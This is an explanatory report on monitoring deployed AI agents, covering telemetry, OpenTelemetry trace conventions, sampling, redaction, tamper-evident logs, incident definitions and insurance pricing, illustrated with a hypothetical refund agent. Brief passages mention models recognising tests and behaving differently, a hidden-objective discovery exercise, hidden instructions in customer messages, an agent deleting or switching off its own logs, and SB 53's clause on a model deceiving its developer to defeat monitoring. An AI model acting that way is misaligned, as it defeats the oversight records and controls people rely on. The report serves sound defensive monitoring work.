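# Monitoring AI agents in production: telemetry, incident detection, risk evidence and insurance pricing

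## Deployed agents, monitoring and insurance in outline

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, changing records, sending messages or moving money, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Banks, software companies, hospitals and retailers now use agents in daily work. Monitoring a deployed agent means recording what it does, noticing when it has caused harm, and estimating how often it will cause harm in the future. An insurer that covers losses from agents needs the same estimate because it must set its price before any loss occurs.

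### One run, from instruction to stop

Definitions of an agent differ in how much independence they require. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for insuring agents, requires the system to take a high-level instruction in ordinary language, form a plan, and act on it with little or no human oversight. This stricter definition would exclude many systems now in service. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use and found that 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks, and agents have since gained some independence.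 In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median stayed near 45 seconds. The broad definition is more useful for monitoring, because a closely supervised agent can also lose money.

A run is one task, from the instruction to the point where the agent stops. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the model takes in the current state of the task and responds with text, requests for tool calls, or both. The surrounding software executes the requested tools and feeds the results back to the model. This loop repeats until a response contains no tool calls. In Anthropic's examples, a quick question might take two or three passes, while a large change to a program might take dozens of tool calls. GitHub, describing the same loop in its Copilot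 agent, calls the surrounding software "purely mechanical", meaning that the model's output alone determines whether the loop continues.

A hypothetical retailer has an agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the customer's account, fetches the order, reads the delivery record, retrieves the refund policy and checks for earlier refunds on the same order. It then issues the refund, updates the order and emails a confirmation. This run takes eight tool calls, one of which moves money. The agent completes 100,000 such runs a month, so it makes 800,000 tool calls and issues 100,000 refunds.

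Most of the agent's mistakes cost little, but a serious incident costs $50,000 on average. For example, the agent might drop the decimal point from a $500.00 refund and send $50,000, or it might disclose other customers' payment details in a confirmation email, which leads to legal fees.

The recorded reason a run stopped is little evidence of whether the agent did its task correctly. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of another agent toolkit, distinguishes a run that finished normally from one that somebody cancelled or that hit a length limit. But a run that refunds the wrong customer can also finish normally.

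### Who is involved, and what each can see

At least four parties are involved in that refund, and an insurer may be a fifth. The model provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, supplies the model. The developer, which may be a specialist firm or the retailer's own engineers, builds the agent on that model. The retailer is the deployer, meaning it puts the agent to work, and it usually bears the first loss. The customer may gain or suffer from what the agent does without having agreed to any of these arrangements. The insurer, if there is one, has promised to pay for some of the damage.

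Their views of the agent barely overlap. Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls from its customers' systems but could not reliably join separate requests into whole sessions, or tell whether the financial trades among them really took place. It estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That average is a poor guide to any one deployment, because software engineering accounts for nearly half of all the calls. At the retailer, the confirmation email alone is one call in eight, or 12.5%.

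The retailer can trace a refund from the complaint to the bank statement, but it has little insight into the model and may not know what an update has changed. An insurer starts with less information than the retailer or the model provider, usually the answers to a questionnaire. Unlike a single retailer, it also faces what insurers call accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80% of deployments use models from three providers, so one defective model could lead thousands of policyholders to claim at once.

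### What monitoring covers

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives US government work a definition of post-deployment monitoring. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. "Post-deployment" covers the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" is any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but not broader matters such as how fast the economy adopts AI. By this definition, a manager who reads fifty of the refund agent's conversations each month is monitoring it, and so is a program that checks every refund.

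The authors sort monitoring into six categories. The questions below follow theirs; the examples apply them to the retailer.

| Category | Question | What the retailer might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of refunds that match the order and the shop's policy |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Failed or slow calls to the payment system |
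| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and high in quality? | Whether customers understand why the agent refused a refund |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Messages with hidden instructions to raise the amount |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to the relevant rules? | Refunds that miss a legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether wrongful refusals fall mostly on one group of customers |

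The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap. If a hidden instruction causes an excessive refund, both security and functionality have failed.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compiled the list from published papers and workshop discussions. It began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts, and a larger one with 157 attendees. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. The report is therefore good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but the center did not test whether any monitoring method works.

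One difficulty participants reported, a lack of reliable answers against which to check a system's output, applies directly to refunds. Customers who receive too little will quickly tell the retailer, but those who receive too much have no reason to write in, so a retailer relying on complaints alone would learn only of refunds that were too small.

### Why testing before release is not enough

The retailer would test its agent before letting it handle real money. Rao and colleagues consider such tests valuable but limited, because controlled settings leave out much of what happens in real use. The same input can also produce different behaviour each time, so an agent that handles one refund correctly may still get the next one wrong.

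Rare failures make the limitation worse. Suppose that a serious incident occurs once in every 200,000 runs, although estimating the real rate is much of the purpose of monitoring. A test of 2,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of producing even one incident. To have a 95% chance, the retailer would need about 600,000 test runs, which is six months of its ordinary traffic. Testers should improve their chances by concentrating on awkward cases, but the results then no longer show how often those cases occur among real customers.

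Some models can also recognise a test, as Rao and colleagues note, and may therefore behave differently in service. The system under test can also change. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent that worked with the old one, because the instructions and checks had been fitted to the old model's behaviour; one team kept outdated models running for this reason. Three quarters of the teams they studied used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions in live use.

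The way people supervise an agent also changes with experience. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had not stopped paying attention. If the retailer's supervisors change in the same way, the oversight in place after a year will differ from the oversight at launch, and no test before release could have included it.

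### Insurance in plain words

An insurance policy is a promise to pay for certain losses if they happen within a set period, often a year. The premium is the price of that promise. First-party losses fall on the policyholder itself, like the $50,000 that leaves the retailer's account. Liability is what the policyholder owes to somebody else. When Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy, the airline was liable and had to honour the discount. It is often unclear whether an ordinary business policy would pay in either case. According to Trout and colleagues, as of March 2026 over 90% of the agent risk that insurers carried was in "silent coverage", meaning policies that neither mention the risk nor exclude it. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI and so has an interest in the gap the paper describes, but other insurers have begun to write exclusions, which suggests that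 they see it too.

To set a premium, an insurer first needs a unit of risk. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for actuaries, call this unit an exposure: one house insured for one year, for instance, or $100 of annual payroll. Frequency is the number of claims per exposure, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplied together they give the expected loss per exposure, or pure premium:

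pure premium = frequency × severity

In the textbook's example, 100,000 claims on 2,000,000 exposures make a frequency of 5%. The claims total $300 million, or $3,000 each, so the pure premium is $150 per exposure. For the refund agent, each run is an exposure. At the assumed rate of one serious incident in 200,000 runs and $50,000 per incident, the pure premium is 25 cents per run. Over a year of 1.2 million runs, that comes to six incidents and $300,000. The actual premium has to be higher because it also covers claims handling, the cost of running the insurance company and its profit.

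The choice of unit affects the premium. If an update caused the agent to make twelve tool calls for each refund instead of eight, a premium charged per tool call would rise by half even if the retailer refunded the same number of kettles.

Few policies cover a loss in full. The deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays first, and the limit is the most that the insurer will pay. With a deductible of $10,000 per incident and an annual limit of $1 million, six incidents of $50,000 each would cost the retailer $60,000 and the insurer $240,000. In a year with thirty such incidents, the losses would total $1.5 million, of which the insurer would pay $1 million and the retailer $500,000.

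Two further terms describe how insurance can go wrong. The first is adverse selection. NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, from the association of US state insurance regulators, defines it as people with an above-average chance of loss seeking more coverage than others do. For example, if two retailers have expected losses of $100,000 and $500,000 a year, an insurer that cannot tell them apart might charge each $300,000, before expenses. The lower-risk retailer then declines and the higher-risk one buys, so the insurer collects $300,000 against expected losses of $500,000.

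Moral hazard arises after the sale, when a policyholder takes more risk because the insurer will pay for losses. The retailer might raise the limit on refunds its agent can issue without human approval from $200 to $5,000. A deductible discourages this by making the retailer pay part of every loss. Records of what the agent actually does could help with both problems, if the insurer can obtain and trust them.

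### The decisions that need the data

Participants in the NIST workshops asked who should do the monitoring, how often, and for what purpose. The answers depend on the decision that the monitoring is meant to inform.

The decision to stop a run must be made within seconds, using evidence from that run before the refund call executes. An average over last month's runs is of little help. False alarms also matter, because a check that wrongly halts 1% of harmless runs would hold up about 1,000 of the retailer's customers a month.

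An engineer who has to repair the agent has more time and wants more detail, including the customer's message, the tool calls in order and the model version. How often the failure occurs hardly matters here, because two runs that failed when the agent misread the same field may be all the engineer needs.

Those two runs alone are nearly useless to managers deciding whether to extend the agent's powers or withdraw them. Managers need to know how many incidents occur relative to how much the agent is used. Six serious incidents in a year is one per 200,000 runs if the agent ran 1.2 million times, but about one per 1,700 if it ran 10,000 times. A sensible manager would also ask how much human staff used to lose on the same work.

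To price a policy, an insurer needs an estimate of the coming year's likely losses in dollars, with some allowance for disasters that have not happened yet, and figures from similar deployments for comparison. A short record without serious incidents is weak evidence of low risk, because even at a rate of one per 200,000 runs, the retailer should expect half an incident a month, and about 61% of months would pass without any.

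## What is recorded while an agent runs

All of these decisions depend on telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself and sends elsewhere for storage or analysis. Engineers have long collected it from ordinary software, mostly to learn whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how many errors it returns. These measurements are not enough for agents, according to an account of running agents in production published by CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source infrastructure software. A failing agent usually repeats itself or produces plausible but subtly wrong output rather than crashing, so its operators have to work out whether it did what it claimed.

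### Logs, metrics and traces

A log is a list of dated entries, each describing one event. When the refund agent calls the payment system, the software might write an entry with the time, the order number and the word "accepted". A metric is a number measured repeatedly, such as refunds per hour or the average duration of a model call. A trace is the ordered record of one run, made up of timed entries called spans. Each model call, tool call or approval has its own span, with fields that describe the step. Spans nest, so the span for a whole run contains the spans for its steps. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, that agent's spans are part of the same trace.

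Metrics take few resources and little time to check, but they hide individual events. Suppose the retailer's 100,000 monthly refunds average $40. If the agent once sends $50,000 instead of $500, the month's average rises by about 50 cents, too little for anyone to notice. The trace of that run would show the mistake immediately if it included the amount.

Teams use metrics to notice trouble and traces to find out what happened. CNCF warns against trying to get both benefits from metrics by labelling each measurement with the identifier of its run. A metrics system keeps a separate series of numbers for every distinct label, so thousands of new identifiers a day can crash it.

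### The kettle refund as a trace

The run that refunded the broken kettle might produce fifteen spans: one for the whole run, six for model calls and eight for tool calls. There are fewer model calls than tool calls because a model can request several tools at once. The table lists the most important fields, with invented values. Its last column gives the names OpenTelemetry had assigned to these fields by April 2026. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry.

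| Field | Value in the kettle run | OpenTelemetry name |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | refund-agent, 3.2 | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Model requested | model-x | `gen_ai.request.model` |
| Model that answered | model-x-2026-10-14 | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Instructions in force | Version 41 of the refund instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` (full text, off by default) |
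| Tool | issue_refund | `gen_ai.tool.name` |
| Arguments | Order 58213, $40.00 | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` (off by default) |
| Result | Accepted, reference R-9917 | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` (off by default) |
| Permission used | Refunds up to $200 without approval | None |
| Approval | Not needed | None |
| Tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | 39,000 read, 900 written | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
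| Time | Started 14:03:07, lasted 21 seconds | Start and end times of each span |
| Outcome | No error; effect on the customer unknown | `error.type`, only if a step failed |

The two model names can differ because a deployer often requests a model by a general name, and the provider decides which exact version answers. If the provider switches versions, the requested name stays the same, so an engineer who had recorded only that name would find no change to explain a sudden rise in bad refunds.

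Permission and approval are also easy to confuse. A permission is a standing rule about what the agent may do, and an approval is one person's decision about one action. The $50,000 refund shows why a trace should record the details of an approval. The refund was meant to be $500, which is above the $200 limit, so a supervisor would have had to approve it. Perhaps the supervisor approved $500.00, and the agent then dropped the decimal point when it called the payment tool. A trace that contains only "approved: yes" makes the supervisor look careless, but if it also contains the amount on the supervisor's screen, an investigator can see that the error came after the approval.

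Even a full transcript may not show whether an agent had permission to act. In August 2026 Anthropic released a service that gives companies transcripts of the Claude Code sessions on their developers' machines. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) points out that these records cannot confirm whether anyone had properly granted the agent its access. The retailer should therefore keep a dated record, separate from the traces, of who gave the agent which permissions.

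### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry defines common names, called semantic conventions, so that different vendors' software describes the same refund in the same way and a retailer can change vendors without rebuilding its charts and alerts. In the conventions for generative AI, the span for a run is named `invoke_agent` and contains a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates this structure with GitHub's Copilot. It also describes two standard metrics, the duration of model calls and the number of tokens used, but these don't show whether the agent refunded the right customer.

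OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires software to record the type of operation and the name of the model's provider. It also requires the agent's version and a conversation identifier if the software has them. It recommends recording token counts. Instructions and messages are opt-in, so the software records them only if the deployer asks for them.

The provider field is required but can still be wrong. Several companies offer their models through the same interface as OpenAI's, so the software that records a call may not be able to identify whose model is behind it. OpenTelemetry acknowledges that the field "may differ from the actual model provider". An engineer at one retailer can easily correct for that, but it would be harder for an insurer counting how many policyholders depend on each provider.

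The conventions remain unfinished. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry gave every field specific to generative AI the status "Development", so its name or meaning may change. The only stable fields on these spans were general ones for errors and server addresses. In June the project moved the conventions to their own repository, and the old list on OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page now directs readers there. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release in the new repository as of 21 August. *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), a developer's article from 8 October, described the conventions as not yet stable.

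Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions in each release of OpenTelemetry's conventions from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a way to record evaluations of an agent's output and fields for the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting models to tools. Version 1.37 also replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A chart that selects runs by the old name will miss every run recorded under the new one and, as Fngi warns, will give no error message. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software to keep the old names unless a user opts in to the new ones, so both sets are in use. If the retailer upgraded half of its servers, refunds would appear to fall by half on such a chart. Fngi recommends translating all names into one set before storing the data, and checking regularly that the charts still cover the expected share of runs.

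Agreed names are useful only for steps that software records. Someone has to write the code that produces the spans, usually separately for each agent framework, and update it as the framework changes. In November 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* described an experiment in which a team of agents did much of this work while engineers reviewed the plan and the resulting code. Tool calls are especially easy to miss because an application often runs tools in its own code, which automatic recording may not reach. At the retailer, the call that moves the money could therefore have no span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* encourages developers to add such missing spans by hand.

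### Why message content is usually missing

By default, software that follows the conventions does not record the instructions, the customer's messages, the model's replies, or the arguments and results of tool calls. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that this content is often large and sensitive, that storing it may be costly or break privacy rules, and that the engineers who look after a system's performance may not be people who should read its customers' messages.

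With this default, the refund agent's trace doesn't show the amount refunded, because the software doesn't keep the arguments that contain it. A $500 refund and a $50,000 refund leave the same trace, a span for `issue_refund` lasting perhaps 0.4 seconds with no error.

OpenTelemetry describes two alternatives to this default. The deployer can put the content on the spans, which suits test systems and other settings where volume is low and privacy rules allow it. Or it can keep the content in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a reference on the span. The project recommends this second option for large or sensitive production systems. As of April 2026, it had not settled how to write that reference and had left a "TODO" in the document. An outside investigator would therefore need the retailer's help to match conversations with traces.

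Cost is a weak reason for this retailer to discard content, and privacy is a better one. Each model call includes the conversation so far, so the logs repeat the same text. If the first call in a run reads 4,000 tokens and each later one reads 1,000 more than the last, six calls read 39,000 tokens, or roughly 156 kilobytes of text. At 100,000 runs a month, that comes to about 16 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. An analysis vendor may charge far more than the price of the disk.

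A simple compromise is to add a few custom fields that are useful but not very revealing, such as the amount refunded, the amount of the original order and the version number of the instructions. These would expose the missing decimal point without storing any of the conversation.

Telemetry can expose sensitive data even when it leaves out messages. *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry Pipelines, and How to Find It* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank whose software started with a password in its launch command. The recording software copied the whole command into the description of the service, so every span sent to the bank's outside vendor included the password, though nobody had chosen to log it. Kröhling's company sells tools for finding such leaks and has anonymised the case, but the mechanism is ordinary enough that a retailer should look for it.

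### Who can see what

The model provider receives the instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls, because the model needs them to continue. This gives it much of the content that the retailer's traces may lack. But the content arrives as six separate requests, and Anthropic can reliably join requests into a run only for its own products, such as Claude Code. The provider also cannot see what a customer does with the output. Anthropic notes that an agent that seems to act alone may have a person reviewing its work later.

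Access to the provider's data is also narrow. When Anthropic let outside researchers study how people use its models, they received only aggregated results, not the raw conversations. Customers can now get more of their own data. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reported that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public trial that lets developers send traces from its platform to the analysis tools they already use. This helps a retailer view model calls and tool calls together, but Anthropic still does not learn from it whether the bank paid.

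The retailer can see the tools, the approvals and its own order records. But if a specialist firm built and runs the agent, the traces may be on that firm's servers, and the retailer will need a contract that gives it access. The payment company can confirm whether the money went out, and the customer whether it arrived.

Often nobody records the final effect of an agent's action. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the trace contains a polite message and a normal finish. The customer may give up, shop elsewhere and never complain. Telemetry from the agent cannot show this, however detailed it is. To find out, the retailer would have to survey a sample of refused customers.

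Participants from many kinds of organisation made similar complaints at the NIST workshops. Rao and colleagues list two gaps in visibility. The first is a lack of direct insight into models, including the data behind them and their reasoning. They cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the model's training data, and the team without that access failed. A retailer normally lacks that access too. The second gap is the poor flow of information between companies. Model developers do not know how people use their models unless deployers monitor that use and report back, and one workshop participant complained that their organisation could not see what outside applications did with its data.

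Rao and colleagues also name logging across distributed infrastructure as a challenge. For example, the refund agent's model runs at one company, its payment tool at another and its order database at a third, each with its own clock and identifiers. Unless the software passes one run identifier through all three, an investigator has to match records by time and amount. Some activity may leave no company record because staff use AI services through personal accounts.

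The report cites legal barriers to sharing logs that better tools would not remove. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot pass on without consent, and a vendor may have promised its business customers confidentiality. A provider and a deployer could each hold part of the evidence about a failure and have no lawful way to combine it quickly. Companies can deal with much of this by agreeing in advance which log fields they will exchange after an incident.

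### Sampling

Sampling means keeping only some of the traces. A common rule is to keep every run that ended in an error and 10% of those that seemed to succeed. This makes sense for finding slow servers and broken connections, but it works badly for agents because the most harmful runs often end without an error. The payment system accepted the $50,000 refund, so the software classes that run as a success and has a 10% chance of keeping its trace.

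At the assumed rate of six serious incidents a year, and if all six look successful, the retailer should expect to keep 0.6 of their traces. The chance of keeping none is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

so in slightly more than half of all years, the retailer would have no trace of any serious incident. It might still learn of the losses from the bank, but it would have to reconstruct what the agent did from order records and emails.

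Counting incidents in the sampled traces would do no better. Since each kept run represents ten, the natural estimate is ten times the number of incidents found. This estimate is correct on average, but it is always a multiple of ten, so it can never equal the true number, six. In any single year, it is zero with probability 53%, ten with probability 35%, and twenty or more with probability 11%.

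If the software chooses which runs to keep at the start of each run, it has little information to use. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry lists the type of operation as the only field that should be available when the span begins. The result is not available yet, so software that keeps 10% of runs will discard 90% of the failures. To keep every failure, it has to hold the spans until the run ends and then choose, which takes more memory and a central place to collect them.

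Waiting until a run ends also allows a better rule for choosing which traces to keep. Suppose 2% of refunds exceed $200. If the retailer keeps all of those runs and 10% of the rest, it stores 11,800 traces a month instead of 10,000, and is certain to keep the trace of any $50,000 refund. The rule doesn't help retain runs in which a confirmation email discloses another customer's card details, because the refund in the same run may be for $15. If three of the six incidents are disclosures like this, the chance of keeping at least one of their traces is 27%.

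A rule that selects which traces to keep can only protect against harms that somebody has thought of. At the retailer's volume, it is simplest to keep every trace. A company with a thousand times the traffic may have to sample, but it can limit sampling to the bulky detail and keep a small record of every consequential action, including the tool, amount, permission and versions in use.

A run's messages may be available even when its trace was not kept, because OpenTelemetry recommends that software send content to the separate store whether or not it keeps the run's spans. The retailer could then have the complete conversation behind a disclosure but no timings or tool spans. Investigators who find a gap in the traces should therefore check that store.

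### Redaction and retention

Redaction means removing personal or secret data from a record. CNCF recommends doing it before anything enters the log, so that people searching the log during an investigation don't find passwords or customers' details. But the sensitive data may be the evidence. If an agent emails customers' card numbers to a stranger, and a filter strips card numbers from every email before storage, the stored email will look much like an ordinary confirmation and hide the disclosure.

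One remedy is to record the type and number of items the filter removed. A refund confirmation might properly contain the last four digits of one card. If the record shows that the filter removed eleven full card numbers, the retailer has a clear warning without storing any of them. The software can also replace each customer's account number with a consistent code instead of deleting it. Staff can then see that one account received nine refunds in a week without learning whose account it is.

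Such codes protect users' identities less than they appear to. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify users, even if the identifier itself revealed nothing. A record of a $40 kettle refund at 14:03 on a certain day probably matches one customer, and anyone with that customer's bank statement could link the record to them. The retailer should therefore restrict access to redacted traces as well.

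The retention period is how long the retailer keeps its records. A short period protects privacy but deletes the records of incidents that are discovered late. Suppose half of serious incidents are discovered within 30 days and the other half later, when a customer disputes a charge or an accountant reconciles the year's accounts. With 30-day retention, half the traces are deleted before anyone looks for them. If the retailer also keeps only a 10% sample of traces, it will have traces for 5% of serious incidents. With six such incidents a year, that is 0.3 traces a year on average.

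Different records can be kept for different lengths of time. The retailer might keep conversations for 90 days, traces for 18 months, and monthly totals indefinitely, because the totals don't identify anyone. It should also be able to stop the deletion of particular runs as soon as a complaint arrives. It should keep old versions of the agent's instructions the longest, because they contain no customer data and a trace is much less useful if nobody can find the version of the instructions it refers to.

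### Keeping records complete and out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change databases or delete files may be able to change or delete its own records. A coding agent told to free disk space, for example, could easily remove a folder of old logs without intending to hide anything. The usual protection is to keep the records in another system, where the agent's credentials allow it to add entries but not to alter or remove them. CNCF recommends an append-only record of this kind for every tool call and every decision about what the agent may do.

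The reliability of a log entry also depends on which component writes it. If the agent itself reports that it refunded $500, that entry may be wrong. The software that passes the request to the payment system can record the amount actually sent. Even this may not be enough for an agent that runs arbitrary code, because it might be able to switch off recording on the same machine. That danger is small for the refund agent, which has only a fixed set of tools.

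Separate storage keeps the agent out, but not an administrator or a retailer that would prefer to forget a bad month. A tamper-evident record makes later changes detectable. Each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the entry's content together with the hash of the entry before:

hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone changes $50,000 to $500 in entry 4,000, that entry no longer matches its hash. Recomputing the hash breaks the match at entry 4,001, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the retailer should send the latest one to an outside party every night. If anyone later changed entries from earlier days, the recomputed hashes would conflict with the outside party's copy.

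The method cannot reveal that an entry was false when written or that an event was never recorded. Privacy law may require the retailer to delete a customer's data, which would break the chain if the data were stored in it. The retailer can therefore keep personal content elsewhere and store in the chain only a hash of that content combined with a secret value, which prevents anyone from recovering the content by guessing. It can then delete the content and the secret value and leave the chain intact.

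Most gaps occur because telemetry was lost, not because someone tampered with it. CNCF advises that an agent should never wait for its telemetry to arrive, so that the service keeps running when the trace store is unreachable, even though the telemetry is lost. This is sensible for most steps, but the retailer might hold a large refund until it has stored a record of the payment.

Lost records are hard to notice because an empty chart looks the same whether nothing happened or the reporting stopped. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes a system in which every service stays available while one transfer between them silently drops events. Error rates also stay low, so operators have no obvious reason to worry.

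The retailer can check its traces against the payment company's ledger. If the trace store is down for six hours in a 30-day month, about 830 runs go missing, and the ledger will contain about 830 more refunds than the traces do. The missing hours may be the ones with the most bad refunds, because a faulty software release could break the agent and its telemetry at the same time. If the retailer keeps only a sample of traces, the comparison works only when the software counts refunds before discarding any traces.

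### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and must help its provider and deployer monitor it. The Act defines the provider as the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For an agent, that may be the specialist firm that built it or the retailer itself, rather than the company that supplied the model.

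Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. The period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Because each party must keep only the logs it controls, all of them may meet their duties while no one has a complete record of an agent's run. For example, the model provider may hold the requests, the builder the traces and the retailer the payment records.

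The Act lists the fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. For these systems, Article 12 requires a record of the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

An agent that only refunds kettles would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, but it probably would if the retailer also let it assess whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The Act does not mention sampling, but a company that discarded the records of nine-tenths of its credit decisions would struggle to show that its logs could reveal a risk. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so if a customer disputes a credit refusal in the seventh month, the company may already have lawfully deleted the trace.

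## What counts as an incident or a near miss

The trace of the $50,000 refund shows what the agent did, but someone has to decide how to classify the event. The retailer cannot measure how often its agent fails until it defines a failure. Some laws also require companies to report certain events within days.

An incident is an event in which an agent's behaviour caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that would have been an incident if something hadn't stopped it, such as a supervisor refusing to approve the payment. A hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses and some ongoing conditions. If the retailer let its agent refund up to $50,000 without approval, that permission would be a hazard from the first day, even if no refund ever went wrong.

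### Errors, alerts, complaints and claims

Monitoring produces many records that look like incidents. An error is a step that fails or gives a wrong result, and most errors do no harm. If the payment system doesn't respond and the agent tries again, the trace contains an error but the customer still gets the $40 refund. An anomaly is an unusual value. A $1,900 refund is an anomaly at a shop whose refunds average $40, but the customer may have returned a sofa. An alert is a detector's message that something may be wrong, and it may be a false alarm.

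A complaint is a person's report of dissatisfaction, and it may concern a refund that was correct. The $50,000 refund was an incident even though it might have produced no error, no complaint and, unless someone had set a rule for large amounts, no alert.

An insurance claim is a policyholder's request for payment, and it depends on the contract as well as the harm. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) estimates the claimable part of a loss by subtracting the deductible and capping the rest at the policy's limit. It then reduces this amount for any share the policyholder has agreed to keep, and for doubt about whether the agent's actions caused the loss. The retailer owed its customer $500, so it lost $49,500. With a $10,000 deductible, it could claim $39,500. If weak evidence led to a 20% discount, the expected claim would be $31,600. This figure is an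 average over many such cases, because an insurer is more likely to pay a claim in full or refuse it than to pay four-fifths of it.

Not every rejected action is a near miss, and a low number of near misses can mean either a careful agent or a missing check. Suppose that 2,000 refunds a month exceed $200 and wait for a supervisor, who rejects 30. A review finds that 20 of those had the wrong amount and that the other 10 were correct but the supervisor misread them. The retailer had 20 near misses, because only those 20 refunds would have caused harm. If it then removed the approval step, the 20 bad refunds would go out as incidents and its records would no longer show any near misses.

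### The definitions in use

The broadest definitions come from the OECD. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This includes harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial and reputational losses to organisations count as harm to property. The definition sets no minimum level of harm, so a refund that is one dollar too high formally qualifies. An event where harm was only plausible is a hazard, a category that explicitly includes near misses.

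The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident". As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

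The item on rights in the Act's list of harms does not include the word "serious", whereas the OECD's category of serious incident requires a serious violation. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so on a literal reading one email that disclosed another customer's payment details could be a serious incident. The $50,000 refund might not be, because the Act does not define how large a loss of property must be to count. DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism of such vague terms. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the European Commission's draft guidance accepts downtime or a significant drop in accuracy as a possible "incident or malfunction", but one of the listed harms must still follow for it to be a serious incident.

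California's law applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" means one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
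- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would take 20,000 of the retailer's typical serious incidents to reach that sum, and their combined damage would not count because the threshold applies to a single incident.

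The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, lists harm and potential harm together. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, describe it as an index of "harms or near harms" and say that people review each entry. The database draws on news articles (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*), so a loss that a retailer absorbs without publicity will probably never appear. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that includes policyholders' private records.

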